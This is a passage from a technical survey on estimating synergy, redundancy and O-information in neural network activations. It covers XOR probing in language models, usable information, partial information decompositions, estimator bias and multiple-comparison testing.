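### Superposition and dense circuits

Superposition is one reason to expect information to be spread across neurons, but it can occur without synergy. Suppose a layer represents three features in two neurons, using directions 120 degrees apart, and exactly one feature is active at a time. The activation pairs are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The second neuron alone identifies the active feature, so any PID with non-negative atoms gives zero synergy. If several features can be active together, their contributions add up and an observer may need both neurons to separate them, which gives synergy similar to that of addition.

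Computation can be spread more widely than storage. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network to compute the AND of every pair among 100 binary inputs, three of which were active at a time. The network had 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs. Earlier theoretical constructions connected each neuron to only a few inputs, but training produced a dense circuit in which every neuron contributed to every output.

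The circuit uses approximately two weights, one positive and one negative, which it assigns to each neuron's inputs in no apparent pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four classes:

| Inputs active | Both weights positive | Only first positive | Only second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
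| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last classes, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 1 if both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. The other inputs add noise, which the network reduces by averaging over many neurons in each class.

This is clearly distributed computation, but it would probably not produce a striking value for any small group. Each neuron carries a little noisy information about thousands of outputs, and losing one neuron barely changes the average. The result comes from a toy model with cleanly separated inputs and outputs, but it shows that searching for small, strongly synergistic groups relies on an assumption about how networks divide their work, and that assumption may be false.

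### Do language models represent arbitrary XORs?

If two features of a text are independent and each is equally likely to be present or absent, an observer needs both to learn anything about their XOR. This follows from arithmetic alone, so we have to test empirically whether a model that reads the text makes the XOR available in its activations.

Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, tested this on LLaMA-2-13B. The inputs were statements about the locations of cities. Some contained the word "not", and each began with either "Alice:" or "Bob:". Linear probes trained on the activations at the final full stop identified the name, the negation, and the XOR of the two with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. The model has no obvious use for this XOR. Marks had expected the opposite result and ran the experiment to disprove a claim by Rohin Shah.

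A linear probe given only the two original features cannot exceed 75% accuracy on their XOR. After Marks shuffled the model's weights, the XOR probe did no better than that, so the near-perfect result depended on something the model had learned, not just on the layer's size. One commenter who tried a similar experiment on a different model also got no higher than 75%, so the effect may not occur in every model.

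The result makes it puzzling that probes sometimes generalize well. If a probe learns to detect feature a from examples in which feature b is always absent, a and the XOR of a and b are identical in its training data. A probe that gave both directions equal weight would fall to chance once b was present. Yet Marks found that a probe trained to detect whether statements attributed to Alice were true also worked well on statements attributed to Bob. Truth probes transferred less well from statements without "not" to statements with it.

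The replies offered two main explanations. One was that XORs arise incidentally, for example because the model computes feature a slightly differently when feature b is present. In support of this, a commenter passed artificial features through random networks and found readable XORs only when the input held many redundant copies of each feature. The other explanation was that a model benefits from having many combinations available before it is clear which will be needed. Under either explanation, the XOR would probably be weaker than the original features. This fits Marks's data, in which the negation lay along the direction of greatest variation in the activations and the name along the third, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth onwards.

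Newgas's circuit is a concrete example of the incidental explanation. Different weights on the same four classes of neurons can produce any function of the two inputs, including XOR. But the weights for XOR are about 2.4 times as large overall as those for a single input, so a probe trained with a penalty on large weights will favour the simpler feature. A similar pattern appeared when Newgas fixed the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. Reading an XOR with a probe therefore does not show that the network learned to compute it or uses it.

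### Usable information

Mutual information assumes an observer who can make any inference, however difficult. *Usable information* restricts the observer to a specified family of readers, such as linear probes. It is the reduction in the best average prediction error, measured in bits, that a reader from that family can achieve by seeing the activations:

usable information = (lowest error without the activations) − (lowest error with them)

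If the family includes every possible reader, this equals mutual information. With linear probes as the readers, the codes separate:

| Information about the target, in bits | One unit | Both units, any reader | Both units, linear reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stored as A + B and A − B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| AND of two bits | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| XOR of two bits | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Rotating the layer also leaves the last column unchanged, because a linear probe can absorb the rotation into its weights. Comparing the last two columns therefore indicates whether a linear probe can extract the layer's information, regardless of the choice of axes. It does not indicate how many neurons the information occupies.

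Usable information also fits the ordinary meaning of "compute" better than mutual information does. Usable information about a label can increase from one layer to the next, whereas mutual information with the label cannot, because a layer's output depends only on its input. For example, if a later unit outputs the XOR of two earlier ones, the linearly usable information about the XOR rises from 0 to 1 bit.

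*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) makes a related distinction between representing features linearly and making them linearly accessible to the next layer. It proves that recovering features with a linear reader requires more from the representation than recovering them when any method is allowed. If few features are active at a time, though, a layer can still hold exponentially more linearly accessible features than it has neurons.

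The drawback is that every result depends on the family of readers. Linear probes would miss an XOR that the next layer could compute easily, while a very powerful reader might extract information that the network could not. Usable information also has a direction, from activations to target, so it cannot simply replace entropy in measures without a target, such as O-information.

### Does emergence require synergy?

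Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. Without such a criterion, they say, nobody can compare or dispute claims that a model, a group of AI agents or a human–AI team is more than the sum of its parts.

They describe three tests. The first measures the synergy that pairs of units have about their own joint future. The second checks whether some overall property V of the system has unique information about the future that the individual parts lack. The third is easier to calculate:

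Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(Xᵢ now; V later)

A positive Ψ means that V predicts its own future better than the parts do when their separate contributions are added. If V is the XOR of two random bits and stays constant while the bits change, Ψ is 1. If V is a single bit copied in ten units, Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9. A negative value is inconclusive, as Riedl and Rosas point out, because the sum counts the same information many times.

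Positive values of Ψ also need caution, because simply adding up units that never interact can produce them. Suppose V is the sum of ten such units, each normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9 between one step and the next. V carries 1.20 bits about its next value. Each unit carries 0.06 bits about that next value, or 0.61 bits in total across the ten, so Ψ is +0.59 bits.

In one of Riedl and Rosas's examples, which also involves a sum, groups of ten language-model agents proposed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Groups without special instructions had strong synergy over time but little coordinated alignment. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their interaction did. In another example, an AI system prompts a person to recall something they would not have recalled alone. Riedl and Rosas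 count this as synergy by definition, since the information appears only when both take part, but many people would not call it emergence.

They acknowledge that the theory does not determine the parts, the target, the timescale or the redundancy measure. In a language model, a part could be a neuron, a head, an expert or a layer. They recommend justifying each choice in advance and repeating the analysis with alternatives. Their guidelines also call for a second redundancy measure from a different family that can disagree with the first. The study of AI agents used Imin and MMI, which are both minima and often agree, so this check was fairly weak.

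Riedl and Rosas also reply to four objections:

- Simpler measures may be enough. They agree that such measures are useful, and present PID as a framework for interpreting them rather than a mandatory calculation.
- O-information might work as well as PID. They accept it as a practical summary, but consider the distinction between redundancy and synergy essential whichever measure is used.
- Other frameworks, such as hypergraphs and causal abstraction, already describe interactions among many parts. Riedl and Rosas reply that these do not classify the information that the parts carry about a target.
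- Neural networks, groups of agents and human–AI teams may be too different to compare. They reply that their predictions across these systems can be tested.

The first two replies make the position easier to defend but weaker. Synergy is a reasonable necessary condition for emergence, and it rules out systems whose parts merely duplicate each other. But if addition among non-interacting units can satisfy the condition, meeting it is little evidence of emergence. Whether a system meets it can also depend on the measure, since the rotated code has synergy about A under MMI but none under shared exclusions.

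### An information-geometric account

Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano (2026), in *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation*, propose a definition of synergy that avoids some of these results. They start with two simplified models of how the sources relate to the target. Both keep the real joint distribution of the sources, but in the first model the target depends only on X₁, and in the second only on X₂:

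P₁ = p(x₁,x₂) p(y|x₁)

P₂ = p(x₁,x₂) p(y|x₂)

They then blend the models by multiplying P₁ᵗ by P₂¹⁻ᵗ and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Synergy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the closest such blend, which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the data using the blend instead of the true distribution. It measures how far the data depart from any combination of single-source explanations.

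For XOR, both models treat the target as a coin toss, and so does every blend, which leaves 1 bit of synergy. In the rotated code, one model is always certain of A and the other is undecided. Multiplying the probabilities lets the certain model prevail, so the blend matches the true distribution and the synergy is zero. Applied to the other examples, the definition gives intermediate values:

| Synergy, in bits | Range with non-negative atoms | MMI and BROJA | Geometric |
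|---|---|---|---|
| A in the rotated code | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Addition | 0.21 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| AND | 0.19 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Addition still counts as partly synergistic. Liardi and colleagues considered measuring only what remains after removing three-way interaction terms, which would give addition a synergy of zero. They rejected this measure because it would not fit into a decomposition of mutual information.

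The account also covers several targets. For two sources and two targets, the geometric synergies determine all 16 atoms of ΦID without a separate redundancy function. Liardi and colleagues checked this on systems with known answers. When two units each flipped their own bit at every step, the only information was unique to each unit. The MMI version of ΦID also gives persistent synergy for independent units. When only the parity of the two units was preserved, all the information was persistent synergy.

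Measures that ignore the direction of time, such as O-information, cannot distinguish an XOR gate from its reverse, in which one present bit determines the XOR of two future bits. The geometric version assigned the XOR gate to "synergistic to unique" and its reverse to "unique to synergistic". In ten further systems of normally distributed variables, each designed to maximize a different atom, the intended atom grew with coupling strength while the others stayed near zero.

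These tests support the definition for classifying known operations, but its results still depend on the choice of units. A XOR B remains purely synergistic in the original axes and purely redundant in the rotated ones. The method also requires every combination of states to have nonzero probability, which researchers can ensure by adding a small constant. Its direct form for continuous data covers only normal distributions. The number of atoms grows even faster than in PID, although calculating the synergy terms alone takes much less computation. Liardi and colleagues applied the method to chaotic maps, simulated mammalian brains and share prices, but not to artificial neural networks.

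## Simulations: estimating the measures from sampled activations

The codes and gates in the earlier examples have known joint distributions, so their entropies can be calculated exactly. For a trained network, researchers must estimate the entropies from a sample of activations, and they cannot tell how large the error is because they don't know the true values. They therefore test estimators on simulated variables whose entropies are known from their construction. In such tests, common estimators can give estimates of strong synergy for independent units, or of no synergy for a pure XOR.

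### Continuous activations in deterministic networks

Suppose a neuron's output is half its input, and the input can be any real number. Each further decimal digit of the output reveals another digit of the input, which is about 3.3 bits of information. The digits never end, so the mutual information is infinite.

For a finite dataset, the value is instead the entropy of the inputs, which is no more useful. With 10,000 different images, a continuous neuron almost always carries log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) note in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that for strictly increasing activation functions, this value is the same for almost any choice of weights. A neuron that identifies the image also determines its label, so every neuron in the layer counts as a perfect copy of the others. A layer of 50 such neurons has an average degree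 of redundancy of 50 before and after training.

The usual way to get a more informative number is *binning*, which sorts each neuron's activations into a few intervals. With m bins per neuron, the entropy of d neurons cannot exceed d log₂ m, so the result depends on m. Goldfeld and colleagues tested several bin sizes on a small network during training. As the bins shrank, the estimates approached a constant 12 bits throughout training, which is the entropy of the 4,096 equally likely inputs. They conclude that binning measures how tightly activations cluster, since scattered activations fill many bins and clustered ones only a few. Clustering is useful to measure, but it is different from mutual information. In a larger network that recognized handwritten digits, even two bins per neuron gave almost every one of 10,000 images its own combination of bins.

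The choice of bins has affected conclusions about whether hidden layers discard information about the input during training. One group put the activations of bounded neurons into 30 bins and found that the layers did discard information, while critics who used unbounded neurons and 100 bins found that they did not. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, confirmed that different ways of binning can support either conclusion.

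### Quantised and noisy networks

Lorenzen and colleagues settled the question for small networks by *quantising* them, limiting each neuron to a few evenly spaced values during training. Their dataset contained all 4,096 possible inputs, so they could calculate the mutual information without sampling error. Networks with bounded neurons discarded information only in the last hidden layer, and those with unbounded neurons did not discard information in any hidden layer.

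Quantisation changes the network under study, and it helps only if layers are narrow. Lorenzen and colleagues found that layers with many neurons lost no information even at low precision, so the measure is again an uninformative constant. The calculation is also exact only for the inputs in the dataset, so conclusions about new inputs still face the sampling problem.

Goldfeld and colleagues instead added independent, normally distributed noise to every hidden neuron. The noise hides very small differences between activations, so the information becomes finite and depends on how far apart the network places its inputs. In their digit classifier, a little noise was harmless:

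| Standard deviation of the noise | Errors on 10,000 images |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 51 |
| 0.2 | 86 |
| 0.5 | 2,200 |

The noise level, like the bin size, is a choice, and it affects the balance of redundancy and synergy. Independent noise turns two exact copies into two imperfect readings of the same quantity. Averaging the readings gives more information about that quantity than either one alone, and under MMI the difference counts as synergy.

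Noise makes the quantity meaningful, but it is still hard to estimate. Goldfeld and colleagues prove that the error of their estimator is at most roughly cᵈ/√n, where d is the number of neurons in the layer, n is the number of samples and c is a constant. Each extra neuron therefore multiplies the number of samples needed to keep the same bound by c². Any good estimator of the noisy layer's entropy needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with d. For a network whose widest hidden layer had ten neurons, the bound required 4 billion samples to keep the error below 0.8 nats, or about 1.2 bits (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, equal to 1.44 bits). In practice, the estimates stopped changing at 4 million samples.

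### Why the plug-in estimator is biased

For discrete activations, the simplest method is the plug-in estimator, which puts the observed frequencies into the entropy formula. On average, it underestimates the entropy. For example, two tosses of a fair coin match half the time, which gives an estimate of 0 bits, and differ the other half, which gives 1 bit. The average estimate is therefore 0.5 bits, although the true entropy is 1 bit.

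The size of the bias follows from the curvature of the function −p ln p. A state with probability p has an observed frequency that varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/N, where N is the number of samples. The second derivative of −p ln p is −1/p, so this variation lowers the average of the term by about

½ × (1/p) × p(1 − p)/N = (1 − p)/2N

The probabilities of all the states sum to 1, so adding up these losses gives

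bias ≈ −(number of states − 1)/2N nats

Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits. The approximation requires every state to occur many times in the sample. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) estimated the entropy of groups of 1 to 20 independent binary variables from 1,000 samples. The true entropy grew in proportion to the size of the group, but the estimate began to fall below it at seven or eight variables and levelled off near log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. At that point almost every sample is a different combination, and the estimate depends only on the number of samples. By their criterion, 10,000 samples are enough for a layer of about ten binary neurons.

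### Five independent neurons

O-information adds and subtracts entropies with very different numbers of states, so their biases do not cancel. Consider five independent neurons, each with eight equally likely values. The true O-information is zero. The formula contains the joint entropy of all five neurons three times, each single entropy once, and each of the five four-neuron entropies once with a minus sign. The corresponding sum of (states − 1) is

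3 × 32,767 + 5 × 7 − 5 × 4,095 = 77,861

The first-order bias is therefore −77,861/(2N ln 2) bits. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the average plug-in estimate, calculated from the distribution of the counts themselves:

| Samples | First-order formula, bits | Average plug-in estimate, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 60,000 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| 10,000 | −5.6 | −4.3 |

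A standard training set of handwritten digits has 60,000 images, and its test set has 10,000. Even 60,000 samples give fewer than two per joint state, so the formula is no longer reliable, but entropy is still underestimated. The joint entropy is affected most because it has the most states, and its weight is positive, so underestimating it makes the neurons look synergistic.

In much larger groups, the error changes sign. With 20 independent eight-level neurons and 60,000 samples, almost every joint state of 19 or 20 neurons occurs only once, so the estimated entropies of these groups are all log₂ 60,000, or 15.9 bits. The O-information estimate is then 18 × 15.9 + 20 × 3 − 20 × 15.9, or about +28 bits, which looks like strong redundancy.

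Measures with a target fail differently on the same data. Suppose the target is a ten-class label that is independent of the 20 neurons. Every combination of activations occurs only once, so within the sample the neurons together determine the label completely. Each neuron alone correctly appears to carry almost no information about the label, so the average degree of redundancy is close to 0. The average degree of vulnerability is 0 because any 19 neurons still identify every sample. The secret-sharing codes described earlier have the same values, even though the neurons here carry no information about the label.

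### Gehlen's simulations of three variables

Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in O-Information Estimation*, studied the problem systematically for groups of three variables. They simulated three copies of one variable, three independent variables, and a pure synergy in which the third variable is the sum of the other two modulo K. Each variable had K equally filled bins, with K from 2 to 50. They used sample sizes from 500 to 20,000 and repeated each setting 30 times.

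The independent variables looked synergistic whenever there were too few samples, and the bias was worst when N was between K² and K³. With 50 bins and 10,000 samples, the average estimate was −3.11 bits, while the true value was 0 and the lowest possible value for such a system is −5.64. Repeating the measurement would not have revealed the error, because the standard deviation across trials was at most 0.08 bits in all three systems. The copies were biased towards synergy only when there were fewer samples than bins. The synergistic variables were biased towards redundancy, so small samples make synergistic and independent groups look more alike.

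Gehlen and colleagues then subtracted the first-order bias. The number of possible states is usually unknown in real data, so they counted the combinations that occurred. With ten bins and 1,684 samples, the correction moved the average estimate for independent variables from −0.377 to −0.142 bits. Much of the remaining error arises because a sample of that size contains only about 810 of the 1,000 possible combinations, which makes the correction too small. With many bins and very few samples, the correction made the estimates worse. For 50 bins and 10,000 samples, the first-order formula with the true number of states predicts a bias of −8.5 bits, which is below the lowest possible value.

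The sample size of 1,684 matches that of a Finnish health study to which they applied the method. In that study, 18 of the 20 most synergistic triples contained a variable that was a ratio of other measurements. After they removed such variables, the correction left the top five triples unchanged but replaced 14 of the top 50. The most synergistic remaining triple had a corrected value of −0.592 bits, well below the −0.142 that independent variables would give.

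### Other corrections for discrete data

Neuroscientists have dealt with the same bias for decades, usually when estimating the information that neurons carry about a stimulus. These estimates are too high because chance differences between the responses to different stimuli look like real ones. In *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015) identify the ratio of trials per stimulus to possible responses as crucial. In a simulation of eight neurons with 256 possible joint responses, the bias became negligible at about 32 trials per possible response, or 8,192 trials per stimulus.

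Two independent eight-level neurons have 64 joint states. If neither is related to a ten-class label, the joint information estimated from N = 10,000 samples is still about 63 × 9/(2N ln 2) = 0.041 bits, and each neuron alone appears to carry 0.005 bits. A PID using MMI then assigns nearly all of this chance information to synergy.

Ince and colleagues describe several corrections for sampling bias. Quadratic extrapolation repeats the estimate on halves and quarters of the data, fits a curve in 1/N, and reads off the value for an infinite sample. It works for any combination of entropies, including O-information, if every state occurs often enough for the curve to hold. Another correction adds and subtracts terms computed from shuffled data, which cancel in an infinite sample but remove most of the bias in a small one. Combined with an analytic correction, it gave accurate information values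 with only about one trial per possible response, but it works best for weakly correlated neurons.

*To BEE or Not to BEE* (La Torre, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 discrete estimators of entropy, mutual information and conditional mutual information on randomly generated distributions. The Chao–Shen and Chao–Wang–Jost estimators approached the true values fastest for all three quantities. Chao–Shen estimates the total probability of the states missing from the sample and corrects for them. The choice of estimator can greatly change the result. For a conditional mutual information in a short program that classifies triangles, the plug-in estimator gave 0.004 nats and Chao–Shen gave 0.127 from the same 500 samples.

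### The Gaussian copula and a continuous XOR

A researcher can avoid counting states by assuming a shape for the distribution. The Gaussian copula estimator ranks each variable's values, converts the ranks to a normal distribution, and calculates all entropies from the correlations between the converted variables. For twenty units with eight levels each, the researcher estimates 190 correlations instead of the probabilities of about 10¹⁸ joint states. *THOI* (2025), a software library for higher-order interactions, combines this estimator with batch processing to calculate the measures for many groups at once.

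However, the estimator ignores all dependence except pairwise correlation. For example, three variables can take their magnitudes from independent standard normal draws. The first two get independent random signs, and the third is positive if those signs agree and negative if they differ. Each variable then has a standard normal distribution, and any two are independent. The signs form an XOR triple, and the magnitudes are independent of the signs and of each other, so the true O-information is −1 bit.

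Every pairwise correlation is zero, both before and after ranking, so the copula estimator gives an O-information of 0, apart from sampling noise. More data only brings the estimate closer to this wrong value. With the third variable as the target, an MMI decomposition based on the copula also gives no synergy, although the true synergy is 1 bit.

The estimator does detect synergy that comes from correlations, such as when three variables have pairwise correlations of −0.3. A negative copula estimate can therefore be good evidence of synergy, but a value near zero does not rule out a joint code. Neurons that output exactly zero for many inputs also cause problems, because their tied ranks do not fit a normal distribution.

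### Nearest-neighbour estimators

Nearest-neighbour estimators assume only that the probability density is fairly smooth. They infer the density from the distances between samples, which are smaller where the density is high. The best-known version, by Kraskov and colleagues, estimates mutual information and total correlation. In *I don't fully understand the Kraskov O-information implementation* (2024), a discussion among users of an information-theory toolkit, Lizier explains how the idea extends to other measures. For each sample, the algorithm finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the space of all the variables. It then counts how many samples lie within that distance when only some of the variables are used to measure it. Using the same distance throughout makes most terms cancel when the entropies are added and subtracted, leaving a formula that depends only on the neighbour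 counts.

With enough samples, this method can detect the sign XOR, because four of the eight combinations of signs never occur. It works poorly in high dimensions, because in a space with hundreds of axes even the nearest neighbour is far away and reveals little about the local density. *FMMI* (Butakov, Semenenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearest-neighbour, binning and kernel methods all fail badly when the data have many dimensions or the true information is large.

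There is little reason to use neural estimators for a few one-dimensional units. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) found that they worked in low dimensions if data were abundant, but underestimated strongly non-linear dependence even with practically unlimited data. Their advantage appeared when ten-dimensional variables were expanded to 500 dimensions, either by repeating each component 50 times or by passing the variables through fixed networks. All the neural estimators then recovered the true value, except one that has a built-in ceiling. This test is relevant to attention heads and layers, which are also high-dimensional, but it relies on the data having only ten underlying dimensions.

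### Neural lower bounds and their limits

Many neural estimators train a network to tell real pairs of X and Y from shuffled ones. In the Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE), the network gives each pair a score T, and training maximizes

average of T over real pairs − ln(average of eᵀ over shuffled pairs)

With exact averages, this value never exceeds the true mutual information, and it equals it for the best possible T. *Multimodal Classification via Total Correlation Maximization* (2026) extends the method to total correlation by shuffling all the variables independently instead of only one.

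The second average is hard to estimate because a few very rare pairs with high scores can dominate it, and a finite sample will usually miss them. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that the difficulty extends beyond MINE. If a method's output is, for every possible distribution, at most the true mutual information with 99% probability, then with N samples its output will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats, however large the true value is.

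The proof uses the birthday paradox. If no state occurs twice among N samples, the number of states may be enormous or only a moderate multiple of N², because repeats would be rare in both cases. In the second case, the entropy is about 2 ln N nats plus a constant, so a method that is valid for all distributions cannot guarantee that the entropy is any higher.

For 60,000 samples, the limit is 27 nats, or 39 bits. This does not prevent us from measuring information about a ten-class label, which is at most 3.3 bits. But the total correlation of a wide layer may well be hundreds of bits, and no such guarantee is possible for a value that large.

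Lower bounds are also a poor basis for O-information, because the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a bound. If DTC is underestimated by more than TC, the estimated O-information is too high and synergy can go undetected.

McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee and estimating mutual information as the difference between two entropies, each estimated by a model trained to predict the data. Each estimate is an upper bound on the true entropy, so the errors partly cancel, but the difference can be too high or too low. *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information* (Ni and Lotz, 2025) builds such an estimator from normalizing flows, networks that reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one through reversible steps.

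### Denoising and flow-based estimators of O-information

*SΩI* (Bounoua, Franzese and Michiardi, 2024) estimates O-information by training a network to remove noise. If the units depend on one another, a denoiser that receives all the noisy units recovers the originals better than one that handles each unit separately. Total correlation equals the average squared difference between the two denoisers' guesses, weighted and summed over noise levels. For DTC, the method compares the guesses made from all the noisy units with guesses about each unit made from its own noisy value and the clean values of the others. One network learns all these tasks, so some of its errors cancel in the differences.

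Bounoua and colleagues tested SΩI on systems of up to ten variables, each with up to 20 dimensions, using 100,000 samples for training and 10,000 for the estimate. For comparison, they computed O-information from four neural estimators of mutual information, including MINE. This required 18 separate networks for ten variables. All the methods were fairly accurate when the variables were redundant and had few dimensions, but the comparison methods became less accurate as the dimension grew. They performed poorly throughout on synergistic systems, while SΩI stayed close to the true values. In mixed systems, SΩI also detected the change from synergy to redundancy as the redundant part grew stronger.

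The results are encouraging, but the synergy in the main benchmark comes from addition. One variable is the sum of the first variable and several independent signals, and the others are noisy copies of those signals. All the variables are normally distributed, so a method based only on correlations could in principle solve the same task. Bounoua and colleagues also tested non-normal distributions, but anyone who plans to look for XOR-like codes should still add such a code to the benchmark.

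Butakov and colleagues criticize denoising-based estimators for needing far more samples and computation than other generative methods and for typically failing on long-tailed distributions. Their own method, FMMI, learns a flow that moves shuffled samples until they match the real joint distribution. Dependence concentrates the samples, and the average amount by which the flow compresses them equals the mutual information. The approach extends to O-information. Its accuracy guarantee improves slowly in high dimensions, because the error bound shrinks only as N^(−1/(d + 5)) for N samples of d-dimensional data. With ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about 33,000 times as many samples, although practical performance can be much better than the guarantee.

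Discrete data need their own version. *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) introduces INFO-SEDD, which learns to undo random changes to discrete values. In one test, the data had ten components and a support size of 12, and the true mutual information was 0.5:

| Estimator | Estimate |
|---|---|
| INFO-SEDD | 0.478 |
| MINDE, a denoising estimator for continuous data | 0.254 |
| MINE | 1.096 |
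| NWJ | 1.181 |
| SMILE | 1.597 |

MINE and NWJ are lower bounds in theory, but both gave more than twice the true value. The bound holds for exact averages, whereas a network trained on a finite sample can fit chance patterns that push the estimate above the true value. The benchmark tested only mutual information, so it does not show how accurately INFO-SEDD would estimate a difference between information quantities, such as O-information.

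### Estimating a PID

MMI is the easiest decomposition to estimate, because it needs only the information in each source and in all of them together. Any estimator of mutual information works, including a neural one if the sources are whole attention heads. For normally distributed variables, the values can be computed directly from the correlations. BROJA requires an optimization over distributions, so if a researcher bins the data first, the bias of the binned distribution affects every atom.

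Shared exclusions can't be applied directly to continuous data, because its redundancy depends on the probability of the statement "X₁ has this value or X₂ has that value", which is zero for continuous variables. Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues (2024), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions*, replace this probability with the sum of the two densities. Their estimator uses nearest neighbours, much as Kraskov's does, and they demonstrated it on data from a simulated energy management system.

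Adding two densities assumes that the sources have comparable scales. If a researcher doubles all the activations of one neuron, its density halves and the redundancy can change, even though all the mutual information values stay the same. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest standardizing sources with similar distributions or, in some cases, converting each source to ranks, which removes the dependence on scale. When neurons have very different ranges, the choice of preprocessing is part of the definition of redundancy, and a report should state it.

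Ehrlich and colleagues list continuous versions of several other definitions, including Pakman and colleagues' version of BROJA and Kleinman and colleagues' neural estimator of redundancy. The definitions also behave differently as detectors. In *Signed and Unsigned Partial Information Decompositions of Continuous Network Interactions*, Milzman and Lyzinski (2021) extended Imin and a pointwise PID by Finn and Lizier to continuous variables, then used both to look for interacting pairs of sources in simulated networks. The atoms of the pointwise PID were large whenever the sources carried a lot of information about the target, whether or not they interacted. Imin gave few false alarms but seemed to miss real interactions.

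### Searching for groups

Even with a perfect estimator, we would still have to choose which units to examine together. A layer of 4,096 neurons contains about 11.4 billion triples. At a million groups per second, checking every triple would take a little over three hours, checking all 11.7 trillion groups of four would take about 136 days, and checking all groups of five would take about 300 years.

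*Greedy search* starts with the most synergistic triple and repeatedly adds whichever neuron lowers O-information most. Each step tests at most 4,096 candidates. The search works if part of a synergistic group already has some synergy, as in many cases of addition. It fails for parity codes, where the smaller groups have none. A search that starts from many random groups and exchanges one neuron at a time has the same weakness.

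*Clustering* reduces the number of candidates by grouping similar neurons. A researcher might sort the layer into 64 clusters by correlation and pick one neuron from each, which leaves only 41,664 triples. This works well for removing near-copies. Searching inside each cluster would miss most XOR triples, because their members are uncorrelated and usually end up in different clusters. Treating each cluster as a single multidimensional variable keeps more information than picking one neuron, but it makes the measures harder to estimate.

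### Permutation tests and multiple comparisons

A *permutation test* estimates the values a measure would take by chance alone. The researcher shuffles each neuron's activations across the inputs separately and recalculates the measure. Shuffling destroys all dependence but keeps each neuron's distribution. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffled values at least as extreme as the real one. Because the shuffled data have the same number of samples, the test already allows for bias. Ince and colleagues therefore recommend the uncorrected plug-in estimator for such tests. Corrections add variance, which makes real effects harder to detect.

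Subtracting the average shuffled value does not reliably correct an estimate, because the bias depends on the true distribution. In Gehlen and colleagues' simulations, estimates were biased towards synergy for independent variables and towards redundancy for purely synergistic ones. Subtracting the bias for independent variables from an estimate for purely synergistic ones would increase the error.

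Shuffling every neuron independently tests whether the group has any dependence at all. Shuffling only the labels preserves the relationships among the neurons and tests whether they carry information about the label. To test whether a group has dependence beyond pairs, the comparison data should instead come from the maximum-entropy distribution with the same pairwise frequencies.

A large search also produces many extreme values by chance. With 11.4 billion triples and a threshold of 5%, about 570 million independent triples would pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 4 × 10⁻¹² here. A permutation test would need more than 200 billion shuffles per triple to reach a p-value that small. Controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the results, is less strict but still requires very small p-values when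 real effects are rare.

Two alternatives are more practical. The first is to repeat the entire search on each shuffled dataset, record only the most extreme value, and compare the real result with those values. This accounts for both the number of groups and the selection in a greedy search. For independent eight-level neurons and 10,000 samples, the average triple has an estimated O-information of about −0.025 bits, and the lowest of 11.4 billion triples would be roughly −0.04 bits. The second is to search in one half of the data and test the best candidates in the other half. With 100 candidates, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0005, which 2,000 shuffles can reach.

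Both methods assume independent samples. Successive words in a text are not independent, so 100,000 words from 200 documents provide much less evidence than 100,000 words each taken from a different document. Shuffling individual words would make chance values look smaller than they are. Splitting the data by document and keeping longer stretches of text together when shuffling reduces this problem.

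## Controlled experiments: small trained networks

Estimation is much less of a problem in small networks. If a layer has only a few neurons, each with a few possible values, a researcher can calculate every term of a measure on the whole training set, then disable neurons to see the effect. Most such experiments use MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, to study how information about the digit is distributed across a layer's neurons.

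### Pairs of neurons during training

*The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models* (Tax, Mediano and Shanahan, 2017) trained 100 restricted Boltzmann machines on MNIST. These two-layer networks learned the joint distribution of images and labels. Each of the 20 hidden neurons switches on or off at random, with a probability that depends on the image and label. This randomness keeps the mutual information finite, so the neurons needed no binning. The sources were pairs of hidden neurons, the target was the label, and the redundancy function was Imin.

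Redundancy was the largest atom at first, but unique information later overtook it. Synergy and the joint information rose throughout. The information two hidden neurons shared with each other rose to a peak and then fell to nearly zero. Tax and colleagues conclude that the neurons first learn redundant information and then specialize. The Imin results alone would be weak evidence for this, because Imin gives positive redundancy even for independent bits, but BROJA and CCS gave qualitatively identical results.

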